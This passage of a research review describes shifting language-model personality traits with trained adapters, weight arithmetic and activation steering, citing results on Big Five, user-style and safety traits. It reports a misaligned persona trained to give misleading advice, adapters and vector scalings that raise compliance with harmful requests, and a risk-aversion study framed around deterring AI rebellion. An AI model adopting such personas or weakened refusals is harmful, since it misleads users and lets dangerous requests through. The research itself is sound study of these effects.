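| Misaligned | 53.9 | 34.1 | 73.5 | 35.6 | 56.8 | 35.8 |

They conclude that only the misaligned persona lost notable ability, which is a little generous, because Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about 7 points under both benign personas, with a standard error of only 1.2. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose by more than 10 points. Neither change was an aim of the constitutions.

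The misaligned persona's lower scores are harder to interpret, because its constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice. A model with that trait should do badly on a test of facts even if it still knows them. In Qwen, TruthfulQA fell by 19 points while MMLU hardly changed, which looks more like a change in honesty than a loss of knowledge. In Llama, both scores fell sharply, which fits either explanation.

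### Ten adapters for the Big Five

A persona such as "loving" bundles many traits, so it is a poor test of whether one trait can change alone. Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (July 2026) applied the method to the Big Five in *Persona Cartography*. They trained ten adapters, an amplifier and a suppressor for each trait. Each constitution describes the model as high or low in one trait, explicitly rules out the opposite, and states that the other four traits do not vary.

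They did this on six models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. They ran the full set of tests, in which judges scored free-form answers, only on Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the other five mostly with a multiple-choice personality test and MMLU. Most of the evidence about behaviour therefore comes from one fairly small model.

Their main change to the method was to have the teacher write the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. The DPO formula shows why this helps. At the start of training, one pair pushes the weights in a direction proportional to

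∇log π(y₊|x) − ∇log π(y₋|x)

where ∇ gives the change in the weights that would raise each log-probability fastest. Anything that has the same effect on both terms cancels. In the original method, the two answers differ in character, but they also have different authors, and GLM and Llama differ in vocabulary, layout and much else. The student learns the teacher's habits along with the trait.

As a simplification, let t be the push from the trait and s the push from the teacher's style. The amplifier learns t + s and the suppressor learns −t + s. If t and s have equal length and are at right angles, these two adapters have a cosine of 0, although they should be opposites. Adapters for two unrelated traits have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain s. Subtracting the amplifier gives −t − s, which lowers the trait but also pushes the model away from the teacher's style. When the teacher writes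 both answers, s cancels and the adapters are t and −t.

Baines and colleagues report that pairs written entirely by the teacher gave directions with fewer unwanted correlations and made amplifiers and suppressors move traits in opposite ways. Every amplifier also had a negative cosine similarity with its own suppressor.

On Llama, each of the ten adapters changed its intended trait more than any other, usually with little effect on ability, but other traits also changed. *OCEAN dials replication* (2026) trained adapters from the same constitutions on Qwen3.5-4B and found that eight of the ten changed their intended trait most. It also found that adapters meant to suppress a trait were less specific than those meant to amplify one.

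### Scaling and inverting a trait

Baines and colleagues scale an adapter by multiplying its weight change ΔW by a number. Across the six models, the target trait rose with that number in nearly every case. This passes the dose test, though doubling the number doesn't necessarily double the trait.

They invert an adapter by multiplying ΔW by −1. An inverted amplifier for neuroticism had much the same effect as a trained suppressor, and an inverted suppressor had much the same effect as a trained amplifier. Inversion might not have worked, since attempts to subtract personality vectors, which are task vectors for single traits, have failed. In the simplified picture, an inverted amplifier subtracts any style the adapter picked up in training, while a trained suppressor adds it. If both have the same effect on behaviour, that effect probably comes mostly from the trait rather than the style.

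The trait also survived when the researchers cut the adapters from rank 64 to as little as rank 1. A rank-1 adapter has the form ΔW = baᵀ, so for an input h it adds

ΔWh = (a·h)b

to the output. The direction b is always the same, and only the amount a·h depends on the input. This is close to activation steering, which adds one fixed vector at one fixed strength. A small change is therefore enough to bring out a trait, at least in the models tested. It does not follow that the model represents the trait this simply. The adapter has a separate a and b for every matrix it changes, and the model may have learned most of what it knows about, say, conscientious people in pretraining. The adapter then only has to make that knowledge show in the answers.

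Developers may want a trait at a specific level, and multiplying an adapter by a number is an imprecise way to get it. In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) instead mix copies of an adapter saved during training. They fine-tune Qwen3-14B towards one trait from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality test built on four pairs of opposites, and save the adapter after every training step. They score each copy on a questionnaire, discard the unstable ones, and keep ten that range from weak to strong. A small network then learns by trial and error which weighted mixture of the ten gives a requested score from 0 to 100.

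The result missed the requested score by 6.79 points on average, and its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the requested ones. Scaled personality vectors missed by 11.36 points, with a correlation of 0.62. Picking the saved copy closest to the target did slightly better than the vectors, missing by 10.18 points with a correlation of 0.69.

The trait grew unevenly during training, which explains some of the difficulty. On the "feeling" side of the test, the score was 61% at step 3, fell to 51% at step 6, rose to about 96% by step 38 and reached 100% only at step 119. When Chen and Pan replaced the learned mixture with a straight-line blend of the two nearest copies, the average error in their ablation test rose from 4.95 to 10.02. A trait's strength is therefore not a simple function of distance in weight space. All of these scores come from a model told to answer as a human taking the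 test, so they measure self-description. The method also handles only one trait at a time.

### Combining traits

Baines and colleagues combine adapters by adding the adapters' ΔW matrices. When they paired a conscientiousness suppressor with an extraversion amplifier on Llama, conscientiousness and extraversion each ended up close to the level that trait's adapter had produced alone. The effects on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict. In another test, they combined openness and neuroticism amplifiers at a range of positive and negative scales, and could set the two traits roughly independently.

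They describe the combinations as approximately additive. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft study of 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, reports larger errors, with trait mixtures missing the additive prediction by a median of 53%. The two studies used different models and built their mixtures differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that a new mixture will be additive just because an earlier one was.

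Adding adapters at too large a total scale can also reduce a model's general ability. Baines and colleagues added five adapters to Llama, one for each trait, each at a random scale, and measured the model's MMLU score. The adapters are roughly equal in size, so the sum of their scales is a rough measure of how much they change the model in total. The model probably loses little ability up to a sum of about 2. Above that, losses become much more likely, though they depend on which adapters are combined.

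Under this limit, a developer who wants to adjust all five traits equally can use each adapter at a scale of only about 0.4. Larger models seem to lose much less, so the limit may matter less at the size of current commercial systems. Nobody has yet shown how many traits a model that large could combine.

### What the traits do to safety

These adapters also changed behaviour outside a personality test, which is what a developer would care about most. When Gemma 3 27B can't solve a problem, its replies become more frustrated over the course of a conversation, and it can end up begging for help in capital letters. Baines and colleagues gave it impossible tasks over eight turns. The neuroticism suppressor reduced the frustration in its replies, and the amplifier increased it.

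The results for agreeableness are less intuitive. Llama complied more often with the requests in CoCoNot, a set that models should decline, when its agreeableness was lower. The constitution defines agreeableness to include altruism and concern for others as well as trust and compliance, so lowering it probably removed some of that concern. A developer who used this adapter to reduce flattery could therefore make the model more dangerous.

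Baines and colleagues then tested the adapters on WildJailbreak, which mixes disguised harmful requests with harmless ones. Raising agreeableness reduced compliance with harmful requests but also made Llama refuse more of the harmless ones. Raising conscientiousness slightly changed compliance with harmful requests and hardly affected refusals of harmless ones. A scaled combination of the two adapters reduced harmful compliance with little extra refusal, which no single adapter did.

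Simple addition doesn't predict this improvement. If agreeableness adds unnecessary refusals and conscientiousness leaves them unchanged, a model with both should also refuse too much. The mixture's smaller amount of agreeableness could explain the result. Otherwise, the adapters interfered with each other in a way that happened to help. Either way, the researchers had to find the good mixture by testing.

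They also tracked Llama's openness through conversations of 15 turns, because they guessed that openness might control how readily a model slips into other roles. The original model's openness varied a great deal. A system prompt lowered it at first, but the effect wore off. The adapter kept it low throughout, as did a method that caps the model's activations along one direction. The result is promising but needs a larger test, because each condition had only 20 conversations.

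### The control adapter

The main objection to these experiments is that an adapter meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged still changed it. Baines and colleagues trained this eleventh adapter as a check, using the same method and a constitution that specified no change in any of the five traits.

The clearest case is a test in which a user wrongly objected to Llama's answers and the researchers counted how often the model apologised anyway. The agreeableness amplifier changed this rate, as expected, but the control adapter changed it almost as much. The control adapter also affected Gemma's frustration.

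Suppose the original model apologises wrongly 30% of the time, the model with the agreeableness adapter 50%, and the model with the control adapter 47%. The agreeableness adapter seems to add 20 points when compared with the original model, but it adds only 3 when compared with the control. The other 17 points come from the procedure and would appear whatever trait the researchers had chosen.

This objection doesn't apply where an amplifier and its suppressor push a behaviour in opposite directions from the original model, because both go through the same procedure and it can't explain both shifts. This is true of the shifts in the traits themselves, neuroticism's effect on frustration, and probably agreeableness's effect on harmful requests. The objection is strongest where a study compares one adapter with the original model and finds a change in a behaviour the adapter wasn't trained to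 change.

The cause is uncertain. The control constitution may not be neutral, since a model trained to hold all five traits steady might become careful and even-tempered. The self-written transcripts may also contribute. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, the draft study of 134 adapters, found that training on these transcripts added one direction that every adapter shared. Having the teacher write both answers removes one common influence from the preference training, but it can't remove what the transcripts add afterwards.

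Baines and colleagues tried something similar to subtracting the common part. They treated each adapter as one long list of numbers and found an axis that separated the original model from all ten adapters. They hoped that shifting the adapters along this axis would give cleaner versions, but the adapters lost their traits. In this experiment, at least, the shift did not separate the trait from the side effect of training.

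Later work on other dispositions has the same problem. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to make models cautious about gambling with money and other resources, on the theory that a cautious AI would rather accept a deal from humans than risk a rebellion. They used four newer models with 9 to 31 billion weights, and trained control adapters on unrelated constitutions. Risk aversion rose, most clearly in the two Gemma models, and every model's general knowledge score stayed within 1.5 points of the original.

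As a side effect, all four models became more inclined to prefer a reward now over a better one later. Dhoot and colleagues measured this against the original models rather than the controls, so the cause could be risk aversion or the training procedure. The strength of both Qwen models' preferences also fell, which could have been mistaken for an effect of risk aversion, but it fell no more than it did with the control adapters.

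### Traits not taken from human psychology

The Big Five describe how people differ, and language models may differ in other ways. Baines and colleagues therefore looked for traits in a model's behaviour. They had Llama hold 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each with a simulated user, who had one of 25 personalities and was placed in one of 100 scenarios. At the end of each conversation, the model answered 72 two-option questions. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that vary together, then reduced the 72 questions to four traits.

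The researchers named these tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (a tendency to hedge). Answers to questions on the same trait agreed well, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1) of 0.72 to 0.87. The same traits partly reappeared when other models took the questionnaire.

These traits were not more separable. Baines and colleagues trained an amplifier and a suppressor for initiative, the trait that accounted for the most variation. The amplifier worked, but the suppressor was weaker and less specific, and both lowered epistemic caution. If the two traits were simply linked, raising and lowering initiative should have moved caution in opposite directions. The drop in both cases suggests a cause common to the two adapters, and the training procedure is the obvious candidate. The researchers tested only one of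 the four traits, so it's too early to say whether traits found this way are better or worse targets than the Big Five.

### Results on the five tests

The adapters do best on dose and worst on selectivity:

| Test | 11 persona adapters | Ten Big Five adapters | Mixed checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Not tested | Passed | Passed, on self-description only |
| Selectivity | Poor, since a persona changes many traits | Partial, since the target moves most but the control adapter also has effects | Not tested |
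| Composition | Not tested | Partial, with a limited total dose | Not tested |
| Removal | Not tested | Partial | Not tested |
| Portability | Not tested, since each model had a new adapter | Partial, between related models | Not tested |

The best evidence on removal is that an adapter reduced Gemma's frustration, a trait that came from the model's own training. Taking out an adapter that was added earlier does not show that such a trait can be removed. It is unclear whether the adapter reduced only frustration, because the published results for Gemma cover just frustration, a personality questionnaire and general knowledge. The control adapter also had some effect on frustration.

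The evidence on whether trait adapters work on other models is indirect. Baines and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and the assistant made from it, in different proportions, and added the adapters to these blends. Adapters trained on the assistant still worked on a blend that was only 25% assistant. Scores got worse closer to the base model, possibly because such models struggle with multiple-choice questions. A trait adapter therefore doesn't need the finished assistant, but all the blends came from the same base model and its assistant.

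The training method works on more models than the adapters do. The researchers tried it on talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1930, after rewriting the constitutions in the voice of a correspondent from 1928. Only some of the adapters worked. One that did was for low conscientiousness. With that adapter at double strength, the model was asked how to resist returning to a distracting place or habit, and it replied "by not going back". But a developer moving a character from one product to its successor would prefer not to retrain it each time. Baines and colleagues leave open whether an adapter would still work on a model that already has a very different persona.

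## Experiments that move and mix traits by weight arithmetic

An adapter is easiest to use on the model it was trained for. With task arithmetic, a developer can take the change that training made to one model and add it to a second model that never had that training. The best-known early demonstration transferred an assistant's whole way of behaving from English to other languages.

### The chat vector

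In 2023 Meta released Llama 2 as a base model and as a chat model. The chat model had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a costly kind of training that rewards answers people prefer. Both versions worked mainly in English. A developer could continue pretraining the base model on Chinese text, but would then have to repeat the feedback training in Chinese, and Meta had not released its data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, replaced that step with a subtraction and an addition:

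τ = θ_chat − θ_base

θ_new = θ_Chinese + τ

They trained the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and added the chat vector. GPT-4 scored each model's answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale. The model with the chat vector averaged 7.03, compared with 6.13 for the same Chinese model fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers instead. With both the fine-tuning and the vector, the model averaged 7.37.

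Adding the chat vector also transferred refusals. On Chinese prompts about insults, it cut the fine-tuned model's rate of unsafe answers from 66.0% to 7.5%. On prompts about crime, the rate fell from 37.5% to 2.5%. Huang and colleagues also tried the reverse order, starting with Meta's chat model and then training it on Chinese. That model gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the insult prompts and 14.5% of the crime prompts, probably because the later training had reduced its caution.

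The vector also carried an unwanted habit of answering in English. With the full vector, a second Chinese descendant of Llama 2 answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9%, but unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5% and the quality score fell from 7.07 to 4.61. Fine-tuning the model on Chinese instructions before adding the vector avoided this conflict, and half the vector was then enough. The chat vector does poorly on selectivity because its scaling coefficient strengthens or weakens instruction following, refusals and English together.

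Huang and colleagues report that adding the vector did no significant harm to the model's knowledge, but their test could hardly have detected any, because the 7-billion-weight Chinese model was already scoring close to chance. It scored 25.9% before the addition and 26.9% after, on four-option questions where guessing scores about 25%. The evidence on English is better. Fine-tuning on Chinese had reduced that model's English score to 1.64 out of 10. With the chat vector it scored 7.04, not far below the 7.91 of Meta's own chat model.

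*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) applied the same idea to successive versions of a model. It moved the weight changes made by supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning from one version to another, without repeating the training. OpenAI would have needed something close to this to give GPT-5 the manner of GPT-4o. But the tests covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following, so they provide little evidence about character.

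### One vector for each end of each trait

The chat vector holds everything that Meta's post-training changed. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tried much narrower components. They used Big5-Chat, which has 100,000 dialogues, 10,000 for each end of each Big Five trait, such as high or low extraversion. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of these ten sets and subtracted the original weights from each copy. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

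Each model's personality was measured with the 44 items of a standard Big Five questionnaire, asked as interview questions, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 replies, its ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of ten human raters. The model was instructed to imagine that it was a real person, so the scores measure self-description in a role. The model also introduced itself in 300 words, and software counted the kinds of words that go with each trait in people, such as positive and sociable words for extraversion.

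Sun and colleagues added each vector on its own at 20 strengths from 0.1 to 2.0, which produced 200 models. The correlation between a vector's strength and its trait's score was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a rival method that adjusts individual neurons. The traits kept growing past a strength of 1, where the model is identical to the fine-tuned copy. With the low-agreeableness vector at double strength, the model wrote "you're just a pawn in my game". Its ability to follow instructions stayed about the same. The main results give each vector's effect only on its own trait, so they don't show whether it also changes other traits.

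Combining traits was harder. Instruction following suffered once the strengths added up to more than 2, much the same limit that the trait adapters reached on the same Llama model. With five vectors, that allows at most 0.4 each. Sun and colleagues built all 32 combinations of high and low traits at four strengths, and measured how well each trait's score followed its coefficient. The table gives the average correlation over the five traits:

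| Method | Llama, questionnaire | Llama, word use | Qwen, questionnaire | Qwen, word use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Plain addition | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Addition with DARE | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Adjusting neurons | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Describing the wanted personality in the prompt beat every kind of merge on the questionnaire. DARE, which randomly drops entries from the vectors, scored slightly higher than prompting on Llama's word use, but prompting did clearly better on Qwen's. All the word-use correlations are low, so neither method had much control over how the models wrote.

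Sun and colleagues attribute the drop from above 0.9 to 0.58 to interference between the vectors. They found cosines above 0.3 across the ten, which is high for task vectors. Interference probably did contribute, since DARE helped, but the two figures aren't comparable. The single vectors had strengths up to 2.0 and the combined ones only up to 0.4, and a correlation falls when its inputs cover a narrower range. Suppose a trait's score is a straight-line function of the coefficient plus random noise, with a correlation of 0.9. Shrinking the spread of the coefficients to a fifth while the noise stays the same lowers the correlation to

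1/√(1 + 25 × (1/0.9² − 1)) ≈ 0.38

without any interference at all. Real scores level off near the ends of the scale, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. A fair comparison would test single vectors over the same narrow range. For a developer the practical result is the same either way, because the limit on total strength is real and prompting has no such limit.

### What subtraction removes

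If a vector for low extraversion holds only low extraversion, subtracting it should make a model more extraverted. Sun and colleagues write that this is what happened, but their scores show otherwise. After subtraction at full strength, all ten scores were lower than the original model's:

| Trait | Original model | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted | Shared fall | Trait effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
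| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.23 |

The last two columns are calculated by treating the high vector as s + t and the low vector as s − t, where t is the trait and s is what the two vectors share. Subtracting the high vector gives −s − t, and subtracting the low one gives −s + t. The average of the two resulting scores, compared with the original score, shows the effect of removing s, and half the gap between them shows the effect of t. For extraversion, the average is 2.05, which is 0.75 below the original, and half the gap is 0.70. Subtracting the low vector always left a higher score than subtracting the high one, so the vectors do contain the trait, but the shared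 part had the larger effect for every trait.

Sun and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the shared part is a tendency to chat and express feelings. All ten copies learned from dialogues in which somebody does this, so every vector contains some of that tendency, and subtracting any of them removes it. After subtraction, the models' answers included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings".

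These disclaimers may explain most of the table. GPT-4o's instructions defined 1 as not showing the trait at all, so a model that denies having feelings would tend to score low on every trait. That would also explain why neuroticism fell along with the four more attractive traits. Subtraction probably removed some of the model's readiness to play a person, which appeared as a loss of personality on the questionnaire. If s simply added to each trait's score, adding the vectors should have raised the average of the high and low models above the original. This happened only for extraversion and neuroticism, though openness and agreeableness started too near the top of the scale to rise much.

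The Big Five adapters in *Persona Cartography* fit this account. They could be inverted, and their training had cancelled much of what the paired answers had in common. Sun and colleagues trained each copy on one kind of dialogue, so nothing cancelled whatever else the copy learned from it. Overlap is also a problem when subtracting activations. Ma and colleagues found that subtraction worked on opposed traits but had limited effect on closely aligned ones.

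Subtraction works better for removing a trait than for producing its opposite. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) started from models that showed evil, sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts) very strongly. Subtracting ordinary task vectors reduced Llama's scores, out of 100, from 95 to 9 for evil, from 98 to 26 for hallucination and from 92 to 32 for sycophancy. The model's results on general knowledge and school mathematics fell by less than two points.

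They compared this with contrastive weight steering, which takes the difference between two models fine-tuned in opposite directions, cancelling whatever both learned. It lowered the three scores further, to 2, 3 and 25. But removing hallucination this way also cut Llama's mathematics score from 77.1% to 0.3%, so cancelling what the models share evidently doesn't guarantee that only the trait is left.

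Perin and colleagues' own method needs no fine-tuning. It starts with a persona vector, scales it to length 1 (call it s̄) and turns it into a rank-one change to a weight matrix:

ΔW = s̄aᵀ

The vector a comes from the matrix itself, with signs chosen so that a·μ is positive for an average input μ. Adding the change therefore pushes the output along s̄, and subtracting it pushes the output the other way. Because a persona vector is already the difference between answers with and without the trait, much of the content those answers share cancels before the weights are changed. Subtraction lowered Llama's scores to 0.5 for evil, 1.9 for hallucination and 14.6 for sycophancy, with almost no loss in knowledge or mathematics. This is the best removal result among these experiments, though the two ability tests don't measure whether other traits changed.

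### Transfer within one family

Sun and colleagues also added their personality vectors to models that other training had already changed. For role play, they fine-tuned Llama to speak as characters such as Beethoven, and combined that change with a trait:

θ = θ_Llama + 0.6 φ_character + 1.4 φ_trait

Beethoven's extraversion rose from 2.4 to 3.9. When asked whether he was ever shy, the original Beethoven said he sometimes was and had always been very shy as a child. The modified Beethoven denied being shy and said, "I am a genius. I am Beethoven." The original Newton praised imagination as a tool for scientists, but after his openness was lowered, he had no imagination. The modified characters kept their names and subjects, although the formula had reduced each character's own vector to 0.6 of its strength.

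The vectors came from English dialogues, but they also worked in a Korean and a Chinese version of Llama. Of 20 additions, 18 moved the trait in the intended direction. The high-conscientiousness vector instead lowered the Korean model's score from 4.00 to 3.38, and the low-neuroticism vector raised the Chinese model's score from 1.43 to 2.00. This suggests that the vectors contain more than a set of English phrases.

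Finally, Sun and colleagues merged traits into a model that answers questions about pictures. They chose 200 photographs that people with strong traits had liked on Flickr, and asked the merged models how each scene made them feel. Ten people judged which of two models, one high and one low in a trait, had responded more favourably. The models tended to favour pictures that matched their trait, and merging only slightly reduced their ability to interpret images.

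All of these targets descend from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model the personality vectors came from. The role-play formula relies on this shared ancestor. It treats the Beethoven model as the ancestor plus one task vector, then adds a second, so the experiment tests composition as much as portability. Chat vectors also need a shared ancestor. Huang and colleagues got good results with a Korean Llama 2 and with a Chinese model built on Mistral, but for the Chinese model they used a chat vector from Mistral's own assistant. A developer can therefore train a trait once and reuse it in every specialised version of a model, but the vectors stop working when a new generation has newly pretrained weights.

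Researchers are trying to remove this limit by matching what a vector does and not where its numbers sit. In its simplest form, the idea is to find matrices P and Q that translate model A's activations into model B's, for the inputs and outputs of a layer, and then use

ΔW_B = Q ΔW_A Pᵀ

Here Pᵀ translates model B's input into model A's terms, ΔW_A computes the change, and Q translates the result back into model B's terms. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) takes a similar approach by matching activations, and reports effective transfer between models with different widths and pretraining data. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) addresses the same problem for transformers of different widths. Both papers study task skills. For character, the translation would also have to preserve a trait's side effects,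 or at least not add new ones, and whether it can is still an open question.

### Mixing what users prefer

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) merged adapters to suit individual users, who may want several qualities at once. They used three pairs of opposed preferences: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained one adapter for each of the six preferences by reinforcement learning on Tulu-7B, a small open assistant, with GPT-4 judging which answers fitted the preference. A user picks one preference from each pair, and the method averages the three corresponding adapters with weights that add up to 1.

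The main comparison was with joint training, in which a single model learns all eight combinations from preferences written into its prompt. Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 53% of comparisons, while human judges preferred joint training in 56%. With only 50 test prompts, this is close to a draw. GPT-4 preferred the merged models to prompting without further training in 55% of comparisons, and human judges did in 62.5%.

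Adding new styles took much less training with merging. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, they trained two more adapters, while the joint model needed retraining on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the merged models 59% of the time. With ten pairs of preferences, 20 adapters would cover 1,024 combinations, though nobody has shown that ten adapters can be merged without interfering with one another.

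Jang and colleagues assumed that users can state what they want. Bayesian Pairwise Merging, the method that Shen and colleagues used to combine their 29 radiology adapters, infers it from choices between two outputs. Each adapter has a matching score, such as clarity, which rates both outputs. Let d list the differences between their scores, rescaled so that the largest is 1 or −1, and let w be the unknown importance of each quality to the user. The method assumes that

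P(the user prefers output A) = σ(w·d/τ)

where τ is a temperature that allows for inconsistent choices. Take two qualities with w = (0.7, 0.3), and suppose that output A is much better on the first and somewhat worse on the second, so that d = (1, −0.5). Then w·d is 0.55, and with τ = 0.5 the user should choose A about 75% of the time. The method begins by treating all qualities as equally important, revises this estimate once from the whole set of the user's choices, and uses the average estimate of w as the merging coefficients.

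The merged models beat an equal mixture in all three of the tasks tried, but they did worse against stronger rivals. The table shows how often judges preferred the merged model to each one, with ties left out:

| Rival | Choices per user | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 100 | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| Equal mixture | 500 | 88.4% | 78.7% | 76.1% |
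| Equal mixture with written principles | 100 | 74.4% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| Equal mixture with written principles | 500 | 88.6% | 59.5% | 52.6% |
| Separate training for each user | 100 | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |
| Separate training for each user | 500 | 57.6% | 16.0% | 49.0% |

In the "written principles" comparison, a language model read the same choices, wrote down what the user seemed to want, and put that in the prompt. With 100 choices, this method did about as well as inferred coefficients on captions and stories. Training a new model for each user usually did better, and did far better on captions. Merging therefore approximates training with less compute, but how much performance it loses depends heavily on the task.

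Another rival method allowed negative coefficients, and judges preferred its outputs in every task with 100 choices. Part of its advantage may come from merging the adapters' exact products, whereas Bayesian Pairwise Merging averages their factors. Simulated users made almost all the choices and judgements in these experiments. The one human test had a single annotator, who was also an author.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) use negative coefficients deliberately in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*. They trained four adapters for Qwen3-4B: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. In training, Qwen3-4B answers a request with each adapter, and a larger model critiques the answer. The original Qwen model, given the critique and a description of the persona, then serves as the teacher, and the adapter is trained to match its next-token probabilities. They leave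 out answers for which the larger model suggests no improvements.

A small classifier called a router reads each request and decides which personas it calls for. If it selects one, the system uses that adapter alone. If it selects two, such as warm and concise, the system combines all four adapters, including the two opposites. On each axis, the coefficients are

selected persona: 1/4 + λ/2, opposite persona: 1/4 − λ/2

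where λ sets the strength and comes from tests on separate validation data. With λ = 1, warm gets 0.75 and impersonal gets −0.25.

This formula avoids the problem that spoiled subtraction in *Personality Vector*. Write warm as s + t and impersonal as s − t again. Then

(1/4 + λ/2)(s + t) + (1/4 − λ/2)(s − t) = s/2 + λt

Raising λ increases only the contrast between the two adapters, while their shared part stays at half strength. The other axis adds another half, so any part common to all four adapters has exactly its original strength. On validation data, this rule did better than summing or averaging the two selected adapters.

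The mixtures still varied in quality. For users who wanted both warm and concise answers, judges preferred the mixture to the warm adapter 89% of the time and to the concise one 72%. They also preferred the mixture of impersonal and thorough to each of its parts, 66% and 63% of the time. But the impersonal and concise mixture was hardly better than either adapter alone, at 51% and 53%, and judges preferred the warm and thorough mixture to the thorough adapter only 47% of the time. These figures cover only the 222 of 247 requests that the router classified correctly. The weak results may be partly because the traits overlap in practice, since a short answer has little room for warmth and is often impersonal already.

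Across single and paired requests, the whole system beat prompting 62% of the time, with the same router choosing the personas for both methods. Its scores on instruction following, mathematics and general knowledge stayed within about one point of the original model's. Shen, Xia and colleagues did not compare it with a single model trained jointly on all four personas, the kind of model that human judges had preferred in *Personalized Soups*.

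### Values or style

These three methods mostly mix styles. Jang and colleagues chose difficulty, length and friendliness. Shen, Xia and colleagues say their personas come from preferences about response style. Each adapter in Bayesian Pairwise Merging improves one measure of a summary, caption or story, and its simulated readers differ in preferences such as whether they like rich prose or plain storytelling. A user's preference for one of these is a value in the everyday sense, but the model isn't choosing between two of its own values or deciding whether to help with something harmful.

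Success with style may not extend to such choices. An answer can be somewhat warm or fairly short, so it makes sense to add a style trait partially. A model that receives a dangerous request generally has to help or refuse, and a small change in a coefficient could switch the decision. Results with the chat vector, which did change refusals, hint at this. In the second Chinese model, halving the vector raised the rate of unsafe answers from 2.5% to 47.5% for insults, but only from 0.5% to 1.0% for physical harm. The full vector had also made most of the answers English, which could account for some of the change. Even so, halving the vector clearly didn't halve the model's caution on every subject.

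A direct test would be to train one adapter to favour truthfulness and another to favour protecting people. Researchers could then vary the two coefficients and record which value the model prioritises in dilemmas like those of Mahajan and colleagues. If the choices shifted gradually and other decisions stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence for separable values than any result about warmth or length.

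## Experiments that add trait directions to a model's activations

Weight arithmetic produces a new model for every mixture of traits, and a developer has to store and test each one. With activation steering, the developer can strengthen, weaken or remove a trait between answers. If each trait were a single direction in the activations, steering would be the most direct way to change it.

### How researchers make a persona vector

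Chen, Arditi and colleagues set out the standard procedure in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and most later studies follow it. *PERSONA* uses it to make ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait:

1. A strong language model reads a description of the trait. It writes five pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it, along with 40 questions and a scoring guide for a judge.
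2. The model under study answers 20 of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The researchers keep the other 20 for testing.
3. They compute the persona vector from the two sets of answers, separately at every layer.
4. They add the vector at different layers while the model answers the test questions, and keep the layer where a judge sees the largest effect.

Many researchers also drop answers that don't do what the prompt asked. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) start with 1,000 answers of each kind and discard any that a judge rates as incoherent or scores on the wrong side of the midpoint.

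For the trait "consistent", the low end of openness, one prompt instructs the model to prefer traditional methods and the other instructs it to offer novel ones. One question is how a teacher should design a curriculum. Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers share, such as the subject of curricula, but keeps every difference, whether or not it belongs to the trait. If novel suggestions also tend to sound more excited, the vector will contain some excitement.

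The effect of adding a trait direction depends heavily on the layer. *PERSONA* tried five layers of Qwen2.5-7B at strength 1. The average trait score was 71.4 out of 100 at layer 20 and between 50.5 and 56.9 at the other four. Carelessness scored 84.4 at layer 20 but 17.5 at layer 25. The best layer also varies between models. Zeng and colleagues found it was usually layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Their search over layers and strengths took about ten GPU-hours per trait.

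A researcher can also use the vector to monitor a trait without changing it. The projection

h·v / ‖v‖

measures how far the current activations h lie along the vector v, and a rise during a conversation suggests that the trait is getting stronger. Monitoring only requires that the direction track the trait. Steering requires that moving along the direction produce it.

### How well one vector controls one trait

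On most traits, *PERSONA*'s vectors pass the dose test. These are a judge's scores for Qwen2.5-7B at four strengths:

| Trait | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
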